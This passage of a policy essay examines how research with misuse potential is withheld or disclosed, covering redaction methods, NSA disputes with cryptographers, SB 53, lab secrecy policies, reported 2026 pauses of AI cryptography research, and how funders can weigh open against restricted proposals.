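The chatbot team could combine methods by publishing its success rates with a digest of the transcripts, giving vetted peers the task questions, and letting a reviewer regrade a sample of the transcripts. That would cover most of what an outsider would want to check, except whether new participants would produce the same result.

| Method | Replication | Accountability | Protection from misuse |
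|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can try, if the files are usable | Strong, because anyone can object | None |
| Redaction with an outside check | Only for the parts left in | Good, if the reviewer is independent and sees everything relevant | Good, unless readers can fill the gaps |
| Controlled access | Approved people can try | Depends on who gets in and whether they can publish criticism | Moderate, because nobody can recall a copy |
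| Answers instead of data | A reviewer can check particular results | Good, if the reviewer chooses the questions | Strong, apart from what the reviewer remembers |
| Delayed release | Nobody outside can try until release | Good, if the team keeps to its deadline | Strong until release, and lasting only if a repair arrives first |
| Hash commitment | None until the team reveals the document | Shows that a document hasn't changed, not that it is true | Strong, if the document is hard to guess |
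| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone can check one computable claim, but not repeat the work | Strong for that claim, if the checking program is sound | Hides the method but reveals that it exists |

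## Who decides what is withheld?

Authors are usually the first to decide what to withhold. Their employer can overrule them, a journal can reject the paper, and a government can sometimes forbid publication. Funders can also influence the decision through grant conditions. Once something has been redacted, an outside reviewer can confirm that it is dangerous.

| Decider | Knows most about | Usually gains from | Answers to |
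|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The work itself | Publishing, which brings credit and jobs | Colleagues and employer |
| Employer | Its other projects and its own security | Publishing what attracts customers, withholding what helps competitors | Owners or trustees |
| Journal or preprint server | How the paper compares with others in the field | Publishing results that people want to read | Authors, readers and its owner |
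| Government | What attackers are doing | Withholding, since the public blames officials for attacks more readily than for missed discoveries | Elected politicians, sometimes in secret |

The people who understand a paper best rarely know what attackers already have. The officials who know often can't disclose it, so an author told that a paper would damage national security has to take their word for it. American cryptographers have been in this position since the 1970s.

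### Cryptographers against the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and also protects American ones. Until the 1970s it did most of the country's serious cryptography, in secret. Then academics began to publish. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a tapped line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, which later protected much of the world's online shopping.

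In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' professional body that published many of these papers. He warned that publishing them, or presenting them at international meetings, could break arms export law, which then covered cryptography. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the agency said he had acted alone. Even so, Hellman gave his students' talks that autumn, because Stanford's lawyer thought a tenured professor would be easier to defend.

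In May 1978 the Justice Department advised President Carter's science adviser that it would be unconstitutional to use export law to make private researchers get a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The same spring, however, the government used patent law to forbid George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, to discuss a cipher device he had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within months, after Davida and his university protested.

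A less visible method of control, through research funding, came to light in August 1980. Adleman had applied for a grant from the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American computer science. An official told him that the foundation would not pay for part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman had not applied to the NSA, but the foundation had been sending the agency cryptography proposals for expert comment because few other people could judge them. He refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency would want to review his results before publication or classify them. After a public row, the foundation funded the work itself.

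If Adleman had accepted, the agency might have gained by contract the control over publication that the Justice Department thought it couldn't have by law. The agency had this opportunity partly because the foundation had relied on it for advice, even though it had a stake in the outcome.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted some kind of review, and the American Council on Education convened a group of academics and officials to design one. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the agency and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish if the committee sided with the agency. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and argued against any restraint.

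The scheme's weaknesses showed in 1989. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, complied. One of the paper's reviewers then gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Xerox had given way more easily than an independent academic might have, and one person who disagreed was able to undo its decision.

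Published cryptography probably made the NSA's spying harder, and outsiders can't tell how much intelligence the agency lost. But it also gave banks, shops and their customers protection that secret research would not have. Because the agency suffered much of the harm from publication and received only part of the benefit, even a conscientious director would have been inclined to restrict too much.

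### Unrestricted or classified

Other scientists had similar trouble in 1982, when Defense Department officials got more than 100 papers withdrawn from an optics conference shortly before it opened. President Reagan settled part of the argument in 1985 with a directive, NSDD-189. It requires officials to either classify federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories or leave it unrestricted, unless a statute provides otherwise. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

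The directive rules out a middle category in which an official informally asks for silence without taking responsibility for a formal decision. Classification has its own rules, and somebody has to sign for it. But the directive doesn't protect research that a company pays for and never meant to publish, and laws such as the export statute can still restrict unclassified work.

The directive also fits biology badly. Classifying the bird flu papers would have locked out most of the world's influenza researchers, and the government's advisers had at first opposed publishing them without any restrictions. Later US policies therefore relied mostly on conditions attached to research grants. Under a policy issued in May 2024, researchers had to check whether their plans fell into either of two categories: dual-use research of concern, and a stricter category for work that might make a pathogen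 more likely to cause a pandemic. A committee at their institution then reviewed the assessment, and the federal funder had to approve a plan for reducing the risks, which could cover how the researchers communicated their results.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and paused federal funding for what the order calls dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. He wanted stronger enforcement, with anyone who broke the rules losing federal life-science grants for up to five years. The deadline passed in September without a new policy. In October, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) listed six earlier federal policies and gave the order as the current one. The order deals mainly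 with which experiments may go ahead, so it gave a university little help with a finished paper whose results were more dangerous than expected.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

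A reader should therefore be able to tell whether a developer cut a passage to keep it from attackers or from competitors, which voluntary reports often leave unclear. However, the developer decides what to cut, and the law doesn't require that an outsider compare the published version with the original, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report. Keeping the original is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, when the state's attorney general may want to know what the company cut. A developer that expects this scrutiny may redact more honestly, but the public could wait years to find out whether it did.

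### When the employer decides

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its internal secrecy policy in 2022. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of powerful AI, and explicitly excludes material that is merely embarrassing. It classifies each project as secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, a private one can be shared with named groups, and a public one can be shared with anyone.

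The company's reasoning starts from the point that secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. If each of 30 employees has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is only 21 per cent. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it is still a good argument for telling few of them.

At Conjecture, one person, the "infohazard coordinator", has access to every secret and private project. At the time, the coordinator was the chief executive, Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. Any employee could ask him to start a project as a secret, and he had to justify a refusal. A private project could be made public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The company was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy.

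Secrecy is thus much easier to start than to end. If any one of a project's five members can block a release, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, the chance that it is blocked is 41 per cent, even before any outsider has given an opinion. Conjecture deliberately made secrecy hard to end because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. It planned to review the policy every quarter, but that review didn't require anyone to reconsider a particular secret.

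Under the policy, the coordinator also decides whether a leak was intentional, and the penalty for an intentional leak is dismissal. The next person in line would judge a leak by the coordinator. Employees share secret information by word of mouth where possible, which prevents leaks but leaves few records for an auditor. Because the company published its rules, outsiders could at least see and criticise them.

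RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, gives more of the work to people outside the project. Under its framework, by Atanda and colleagues, the lead researcher and the organisation's leadership assess a project before it starts, while it is running and when it ends, and an independent body checks their judgement. They rate the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the two ratings together place the project in one of four classes, from no risk to critical risk. A project in a high-risk class might continue without publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases the organisation would stop it.

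Repeating the assessment matters because dangerous results can come from projects that looked harmless. But a five-point scale is crude. If the top level covers everything from thousands of deaths to millions, two projects in the same square may need very different treatment. Researchers also supply most of the information used to rate their own work. Atanda and colleagues accept that their approach relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short, but they criticise earlier official reviews as slow and opaque. If an outside body takes a year to answer, researchers will be tempted to describe their work as harmless.

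### Journals see the paper last

By the time an editor reads a paper, the authors have finished the experiments and may have shown the results to dozens of people. Editors can still find expert reviewers quickly. They also see many similar papers, so they are well placed to notice when one goes further than the rest, but they seldom know anything about attackers.

WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a meeting with publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher on 30 September 2025. Journals ask authors to declare possible dangers, send papers they are unsure about to experts, and escalate the hardest cases. But publishers define dual-use research in different ways, and many researchers don't recognise it in their own work, so a system that starts with an author's declaration will miss some of it.

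Authors rejected by one journal can also publish elsewhere. At least two journals had rejected the horsepox paper before PLOS ONE accepted it, though not necessarily for security reasons. Because authors need only one acceptance, the most permissive journal in effect decides for all the journals, much as the most optimistic team does when several teams hold the same result. WHO reports support for more consistent assessments and better handling of sensitive data and code. Shared standards would help with authors who want to publish in a respectable journal, but not with those willing to post their work on a personal website.

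### A committee, a form and a public log

Navaie proposes a procedure to stop researchers from using danger as an excuse to withhold whatever they like. A committee of at least three people meets for each decision to withhold something. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the necessary knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named external reviewer. For research that will justify releasing an AI system, Navaie wants a standing body with recorded minutes, like the ethics boards that approve medical trials.

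The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible that is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger
- which level of disclosure the committee has chosen
- a date or condition for reconsidering

A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee then publishes a log entry listing the level of disclosure, the categories of material withheld, the review date and the members who signed.

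Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent, or that the review date has passed. A new committee hears the appeal, but up to half of its members may have taken part in the original decision, which seems too generous to the people whose judgement is in question.

The form has a more serious gap: it covers the harm from release in detail but omits the harm from withholding. A committee could complete all five parts without considering whether attackers have a substitute, who needs the material to defend themselves, or whether anyone will be able to check the result. Two more parts would fix this. Navaie doesn't explain how the committee should vote, either. If every member has a veto, the committee will restrict too much if approval is needed to publish, and too little if approval is needed to withhold.

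Even so, the procedure improves on most current practice because it produces a dated decision that reviewers sign publicly. This gives reviewers a reason to be careful and lets critics know whom to ask.

### Can a log entry reveal too much?

Navaie argues that disclosing that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, lets others scrutinize the decision without defeating the restriction's purpose. This is probably true of most restrictions. For example, if a company logs that it has withheld test questions until 2028, attackers learn nothing useful.

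A log of withheld work can give away more when the main secret is that a result exists. Suppose a laboratory that studies a single virus logs that it has withheld a method, and the outside expert who signed the entry is known for work on one particular trait of that virus. A knowledgeable reader could guess what the laboratory had found, more from the expert's name than from the entry's category. In cryptography, an entry signed by three specialists in the same kind of mathematics would similarly show a rival where to look.

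Conjecture did the opposite of keeping a log. Under its policy, people should ideally not know even how many secret projects exist unless they need to. The company also considers it hazardous to reveal that it is using a published technique to train AI faster, because that could draw attention to the technique. Employees who are asked directly may say that they are following a secrecy policy. This approach protects secrets better than a log, but outsiders cannot count the restrictions or tell whether the company ever lifts one.

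An organisation can make its log less revealing by publishing entries once a year, using broad categories, and listing all the year's reviewers together. This gives away little if the organisation restricts fifty items a year. A laboratory that restricts only one could report through its university, so that readers don't know which department made the entry. But nobody can appeal against a decision they haven't heard of, and a year is a long time for defenders to go without material that would have helped them. In the few cases where even a delayed entry is dangerous, the committee could give the full record to an outside body with the power to reopen the decision.

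Leaving an entry out isn't always safe either. American physics journals revealed something in the 1940s merely by getting thinner.

### Two decisions about AI and cryptography

In late 2026 Anthropic made opposite decisions about two sets of findings. On 30 November it published four papers presenting an internal AI model's results on lattice cryptography, which underlies the main new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the others support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic released the proofs in a computer-checkable form, so readers don't have to trust the company or its model about the mathematics.

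They did need experts to explain the practical consequences. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the US standards. The group expected the attack to improve, though, and advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, explains that the attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems now in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

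Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement, in which they withheld their methods relating to weaknesses in cryptography that people already depend on. They described these weaknesses as unrelated to the lattice papers. They were consulting the US government, tightening security around their most capable models, and adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

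The difference between the two decisions is easy to defend. Publishing the lattice attack exposed hardly anybody, and designers can respond before most organisations have installed the new systems. Publishing the other methods could expose everyone who hasn't yet replaced the old systems. But outsiders have much less information about the process behind the second decision. The statement names no independent cryptographer who has checked the findings, gives no date for reconsidering the decision, and offers no way to appeal. By Navaie's standard, this announcement provides only part of a log entry.

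### What is known about the reported pause

News reports suggest that the government also influenced which research the companies could do. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists the reports in order. The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. A few days later, The New York Times attributed pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic to a request from the NSA. Axios and Reuters reported more on 6 December.

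*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, relies on two unnamed sources. They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They also said the agency had shown companies possible rules under which people doing sensitive cryptography in the AI industry would need government security clearances, the NSA would see significant code-breaking findings first, and AI companies would limit customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them.

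| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses and consulted the government about disclosure | Both companies, on the record |
| Both are adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography | Both companies, on the record |
| The government has decided that it controls how such work is done and who sees it | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a podcast |
| Three companies paused research at the NSA's request | Unnamed sources |
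| Anthropic's pause began in October | One unnamed source |
| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look at findings | Two unnamed sources |
| The government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models | Axios, with no source given |

On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the laboratories to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which were targeting their models, research and staff (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the statement appeared to answer the reports about cryptography. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked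 companies to pause or narrow that research. Its denial doesn't settle the question, because an agency could ask for a pause in one field and still believe that it wasn't slowing technology in general.

The accounts from unnamed sources don't fully agree. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked the laboratories to pause but that it is unclear whether all of them did, whereas Reuters' sources said that all three had. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the clearances as a planned requirement, but the Reuters report it is based on says only that the NSA is weighing them. Four news organisations reported similar things, which is decent evidence that some request was made, but weaker evidence than four independent checks because the same few people may have talked to several reporters.

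Altman's remarks are the best public evidence that the government is doing more than advising. He called encryption a special case and said the government had rightly claimed the decision about "who sees what when." He was defending an arrangement his own company had accepted, and he did not describe its terms.

### On whose authority?

The NSA has no obvious legal authority to impose such rules. NSDD-189 doesn't protect the companies, because they pay for the research themselves. But the government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, with exceptions for subjects such as nuclear weapons and some patent applications. Requiring clearances for private mathematics would probably take a new law, a contract or the companies' consent.

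If the arrangement rests on consent, it resembles the review that cryptographers accepted in 1981 but lacks some of its protections. Authors in the 1980s knew the terms, could appeal to a committee, and could publish in the end. Nobody has announced comparable terms for AI companies. Their researchers may also have less freedom to refuse than Adleman did, since the companies need the government's goodwill on many other matters. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

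The NSA also has a conflict of interest. If the agency saw a new weakness first, it could warn defenders, but it could also read other people's messages before they could protect themselves. Wheatley quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian, who told Reuters that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In 2013, newspapers reported from leaked documents that the NSA had promoted a standard for generating random numbers while knowing how to exploit it. The US standards agency later withdrew its recommendation of the standard.

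The US government already has a process in which several departments decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it secret for spying. The NSA runs the secretariat, but the Commerce Department and others with an interest in defence take part in the decision. A similar group could decide who hears about weaknesses in cryptography. But the government may be moving away from group decisions, since the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes an executive order that lets the NSA's director decide when to share the government's assessments of AI models' cyber abilities with developers and researchers.

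### Would slowing the research help?

Goldwasser supports closer coordination with security agencies and responsible disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing research. In her view, people trust modern cryptography because it has survived decades of open attack, and slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The article declares her commercial interest as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

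Her distinction is useful because the two kinds of restriction have different drawbacks. When a method is withheld, the people who found it can still warn others that a system is weak. If nobody looks for the weakness, there may be no warning, and the public can't judge what it has lost.

The case for a pause depends on how an adversary would get the result. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the laboratories' work. If theft is the quickest route, research at a poorly defended company may help attackers more than defenders, and pausing until its security improves makes sense. If a foreign laboratory would soon make the discovery anyway, the pause mostly delays defenders. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause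 would have used up about two-thirds of the lead, though a general lag between models is a poor measure of how soon somebody will break a particular cipher.

Defenders may also gain less than usual from further research on attacks against the old systems. The NSA has already urged a faster move to the new standards, so another weakness in the old ones might change only the order in which organisations replace them. Research on the new standards could help defenders more, because any serious flaw in lattice cryptography would cost much less to fix now than after every bank and hospital has switched. A pause on all AI-powered cryptography would stop that research too, so even an official who favours restricting attacks on old systems has good reason to let work like the lattice papers continue.

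## How can a funder stay neutral between open and restricted work?

Journals and governments usually deal with research that has already started. A funder decides which research happens, and it can set the terms of disclosure before anyone has a result to protect. It may leave dangerous but necessary work undone if it favors openness too strongly, or pay for work that nobody can check if it is too easily impressed by secrecy.

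A funder might try to avoid both mistakes by being neutral. That could mean giving open and restricted projects equal shares of the money, putting them through the same procedure, or demanding equally good reasons for either choice.

### Three meanings of neutrality

Splitting money equally between open and restricted work is easy to check but hard to defend. Suppose a funder has $10 million, enough for 20 grants of $500,000, and receives 60 open proposals and 10 restricted ones. If 60 per cent of each kind are good, it has 36 good open proposals and 6 good restricted ones. To split the money equally, it would have to fund all 10 restricted proposals, including 4 bad ones, and reject 26 good open ones. Equal success rates would avoid this problem, but they would stop being neutral if one group had a larger share of good proposals.

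An equal procedure gives every proposal the same form, the same reviewers and the same number of hours. This works when reviewers can see as much of one proposal as of another. But a restricted proposal may reach them with its method removed, and reviewers who follow the same procedure then won't assess it as well as an open one.

The remaining option is to require both open and restricted projects to justify their approach. An open project has to explain why its results will be safe to publish, and a restricted project has to explain what harm the restriction would prevent and how anyone will check the work. The funder holds both to the same standard of evidence and gives reasons for its own decision. A team studying why chatbots flatter their users could probably justify publication in a sentence, while a team working on a dangerous virus may need several pages, whether it wants to publish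 its method or withhold it.

Only this last meaning makes sense as a general rule, because it lets a funder award money on merit and adapt its review procedure to what reviewers need to see. A funder could give 95 per cent of its money to open projects and still be neutral, if those were the better proposals.

It is also the hardest to check from outside, since a funder can write a plausible reason for almost any decision. One test is whether the funder would apply the same reason if the proposal's label were switched between open and restricted. For example, "We couldn't assess the method" is a fair reason to reject a restricted proposal if the funder also rejects open proposals with methods it can't assess, and if it first offered the restricted team a way to show the method in confidence.

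### What weaker review costs

Using the same review procedure for open and restricted proposals can lead a funder to accept more bad restricted work. Suppose a funder receives 100 open and 100 restricted proposals, and 60 of each are good. All the good proposals pass review. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the bad open proposals but only 40 per cent of the bad restricted ones, because they see less of each one. As a result, 8 bad open proposals and 24 bad restricted ones pass.

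| | Open | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals funded | 60 | 60 |
| Bad proposals funded | 8 | 24 |
| Share of funded grants that are bad | 12% | 29% |
| Expected waste on a $500,000 grant | $59,000 | $143,000 |

A confidential review would save about $84,000 per grant if it let reviewers see as much of a restricted proposal as of an open one. It is worth paying for if it costs less than that.

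The $84,000 also has to cover reviews of the proposals that fail. With the better review, the funder would have to examine about 147 restricted proposals to make 100 grants, so the break-even cost is about $57,000 per proposal. Three specialists working three days each at $1,500 a day would cost $13,500, well below that. On a $50,000 grant, the break-even cost falls to about $5,700, so the same review would cost more than it saved. A small funder might instead pay one specialist for a day or two.

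These percentages are invented. A real funder would have to estimate how often its reviewers miss bad proposals, perhaps by examining old grants that turned out badly. The example also treats a bad grant only as wasted money, although a careless team with hazardous material could do much greater harm. Reviewers who can't see a method may also reject good work. If they turned down a quarter of the good restricted proposals for that reason, 15 good projects in every 100 proposals would go unfunded, and a count of wasted grants would not include them.

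### Who asks for secrecy?

Restricted proposals may be worse on average than open ones, although the example so far assumes they are equally good. The reason is what economists call adverse selection, in which the terms of a deal tend to attract the people the less informed side would least like to deal with. Secrecy appeals to applicants with dangerous results, who have a good reason to want it, but also to applicants with no results, who want to avoid scrutiny.

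In the example, a bad proposal has a 20 per cent chance of funding if it is open and a 60 per cent chance if it is restricted, so an applicant with a weak idea can triple the chance of funding by calling it sensitive. If half of the 40 applicants with bad open proposals did this, the restricted group would contain 60 good proposals and 60 bad ones. The funder would approve 36 of the bad ones. Bad proposals would then receive 37.5 per cent of its restricted grants, up from 29 per cent, and their share of its open grants would fall to about 6 per cent. Few of these applicants would have to be dishonest, since a team can sincerely overestimate how dangerous its work is, partly because danger makes the work seem important.

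Applicants can also try several funders. If three funders with the same error rates judged independently, the chance that at least one would approve a bad proposal would be 49 per cent for open work and 94 per cent for restricted work.

A funder that notices the problem may start to distrust every restricted proposal, which can make the problem worse. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970 using second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls. Similarly, strong teams with hazardous results could take their work to a company or a government agency, while weak teams kept applying to the funder.

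Confidential review is a better answer because a team with a real result risks little by showing it to a reviewer it trusts, while a team with nothing to show can no longer hide that behind secrecy. Refusing a confidential review is therefore evidence of a weak proposal, but not proof, since an honest team may fear that the reviewer is a competitor or that the funder's computers are insecure. The funder should offer a choice of reviewers and a room with no internet connection before it draws any conclusion from a refusal.

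Applicants may also hide a danger if admitting it would hurt their chances. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, states in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, that declaring such a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions". It promises to fund the work if the team has suitable safeguards and responsible oversight. This is close to a neutrality rule, but it doesn't protect applicants who plan to withhold results. UKRI still expects researchers to follow its open research policies once they have dealt with the security concerns.

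### From proposal to final report

Suppose the team behind the hypothetical chatbot study applies for $500,000. Its application would include a disclosure plan, agreed before the work starts, that sets out what the team will release, to whom, when, and who decides. The team might promise to publish the success rates within three months of the last session, whatever they turn out to be, to give vetted peers the task questions, and to withhold the transcripts. The promise to publish the rates regardless of the result matters most, because it stops the team from publishing small effects and withholding large ones. A team doing open work would fill in the same form, probably in a few minutes.

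The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced part of such a plan in June 2025. Its *Latest from the FMF* describes a large trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology, funded jointly with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results, and that review would determine whether and when they were published. This seems to be the trial of 153 novices whose results appeared in February 2026.

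Because the Forum had announced the trial, outsiders would have noticed if no results followed. But it gave no criteria or deadline for the board's decision, so a long silence could have meant that the result was frightening, that it embarrassed a member company, or just that the board was slow.

Next, specialists judge the scientific merit in confidence. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), written for funders by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends reviewing hazards after this step, and only for shortlisted proposals. This saves a lot of effort, but the merit reviewers may have read hazardous details before anyone has considered whether they should. The funder can avoid this by requesting a short, non-sensitive summary first and using it to decide who may read the full proposal.

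Some funders can't reliably keep a hazardous proposal from leaking. In 2023 an applicant asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety research, about its policy on information hazards. A fund manager replied that the managers were reasonably good at discretion but had neither the processes nor the software to prevent leaks with much confidence. The manager said the fund would probably be "a bad place to host such an evaluation" for a very hazardous proposal, though a manager might be able to suggest another funder. This answer would be more useful on the application form, where applicants would see it before sending anything.

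The hazard review should have its own reviewers and its own verdict. If the funder averaged the scores, a project with 9 out of 10 for merit and 2 for safety could tie with a safe but mediocre one. Separate reviews also discourage the assumption that dangerous work must be important. NTI's questions cover how much harm the work could do, how likely that harm is, and whether a safer experiment or another use of the money would bring the same benefit. The hazard reviewers shouldn't stand to gain from controlling the results, as the National Security Agency might have if Leonard Adleman had accepted its grant.

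What a funder pays for affects whether a team chooses open or restricted work. Open projects need money to clean and document their data, and restricted ones need secure computers and visits from reviewers. A funder that covers only one set of costs subsidises that choice. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* provides for biosecurity training and for people to manage biological risks where an institution has no suitable staff of its own. Applicants to the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, can request dedicated hardware for security reasons, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

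During the project, the funder pays in instalments as the team reaches milestones, which someone outside the team confirms. Four months into the chatbot study, for example, an inspector could confirm without reading any transcripts that 40 of the 80 novices had finished their sessions. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, based on milestone reports. Each shortlisted applicant works with a "research sponsor" who helps improve the proposal. The institute keeps the sponsor off the assessment panel to avoid bias, but monitoring after the award typically includes monthly calls with the sponsor. Someone who helped design a project may be slow to notice that it is failing, so a restricted project, which has few other observers, needs a different inspector.

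Two British research councils and a medical charity (BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust, 2015) wrote that their checks on grant applications would not identify risks that arise as the research progresses, and would not by themselves stop someone who meant to do harm. NTI now advises funders to require a plan for pausing work and notifying the funder of any unexpected finding with serious consequences. EcoHealth's dispute over what counted as immediate notification suggests that the plan should set a deadline in hours and name a person to telephone.

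An open project needs this rule as much as a restricted one, and a strict openness condition can conflict with it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* sets out the terms for money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, in a joint call for proposals. Grantees must release code under an open licence within three months of creating it and make data freely available and searchable. The only stated exception for data is privacy law. A team that unexpectedly produced dangerous data would have to ask for a waiver, or argue that Google's AI Principles, which it must also follow, forbid the release. Applicants can decline these terms and still compete for the other partners' money. This is a sensible way for funders with different views to work together, though it leaves restricted projects with less money to compete for.

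Each restriction also needs a date for reconsidering it. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said that a set of about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats was awaiting an information hazard review, but gave no date for a decision. The chatbot team could agree to reconsider the restriction on its transcripts after two years, when the model it tested will probably be obsolete.

Finally, the funder publishes totals: how many open and restricted proposals it received, how many it funded, how much they cost, and how many restrictions are past their review date. A funder with only one or two restricted grants a year could combine several years so that the totals don't identify a particular laboratory. To check for bias, the funder could compare how often the central claims of open and restricted projects survive independent verification. This is more informative than comparing the share of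 proposals funded, which may differ because one group had better proposals. The funder has probably been too lenient with restricted projects if their claims fail much more often than those of open projects, and may have been too strict if they fail much less often.

### What funders require now

In 2018 NTI observed that funders had no specific requirements for recognising and reducing biological risks. It has since persuaded some of them to accept voluntary ones. Signatories of NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) commit to reviewing biosafety and biosecurity before they fund a project, checking compliance afterwards, writing a plan for doing both, putting someone in charge, and sharing good practice. NTI lists the founding signatories as the vaccine funder CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund.

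The Compact leaves most of the details to each signatory. Its suggestions include reviewing information hazards before funding, reserving part of each grant for safety, inspecting laboratories, and writing contract clauses that let the funder review publications or stop payment. Signatories can report their progress to one another at a forum, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, but the five commitments don't include public reporting.

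In its 2026 guidance, NTI asks funders to check that a team has a pre-publication plan that identifies sensitive data, specifies who must approve its release, and includes measures to reduce the danger. The plan doesn't have to cover what would be lost by withholding the data, a gap it shares with Navaie's form for restriction committees. The guidance also has no method of its own for purely computational research, and it excludes AI-enabled design of organisms and genetic sequences, for which NTI is preparing a separate framework. Funders would benefit most from publication advice on this kind of work, because it needs no dangerous samples and information is therefore a larger part of its risk.

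Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for NTI's guidance, but its own public calls contain little of this. Its *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity, which closed in May 2026, invited applications of up to 500 words and came from a team expecting to direct more than $100 million this year. One suggested project was an organisation that would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get around AI companies' safeguards, and would therefore accumulate a list of methods that work. The call doesn't mention publication, information hazards, or how to submit sensitive details. Coefficient Giving may deal with these issues privately during the one or two months it spends investigating a selected proposal, but applicants can't tell in advance.

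Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through its earlier call for technical AI safety research, *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It required promising applicants to supply research plans, a timeline, a budget and a description of their organisation, but not a disclosure plan. For small grants, it expected that this information and a short video call would usually be enough.

The AI Safety Fund has clearer rules. AI companies and philanthropists created it in 2023 to support independent research. AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity projects costing up to $600,000, expected researchers to make their products openly available, but let them justify limited access where openness would cause harm or compromise privacy. All applicants had to explain how they would protect sensitive data, how other scientists would validate the findings, and how they would handle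 unexpected discoveries. These rules come close to making researchers justify openness and restriction equally, although the fund didn't explain what would count as a sufficient justification. The fund also asked applicants whether it could share strong applications with other funders. This is convenient for most applicants, but a team with a hazardous proposal would have to remember to refuse.

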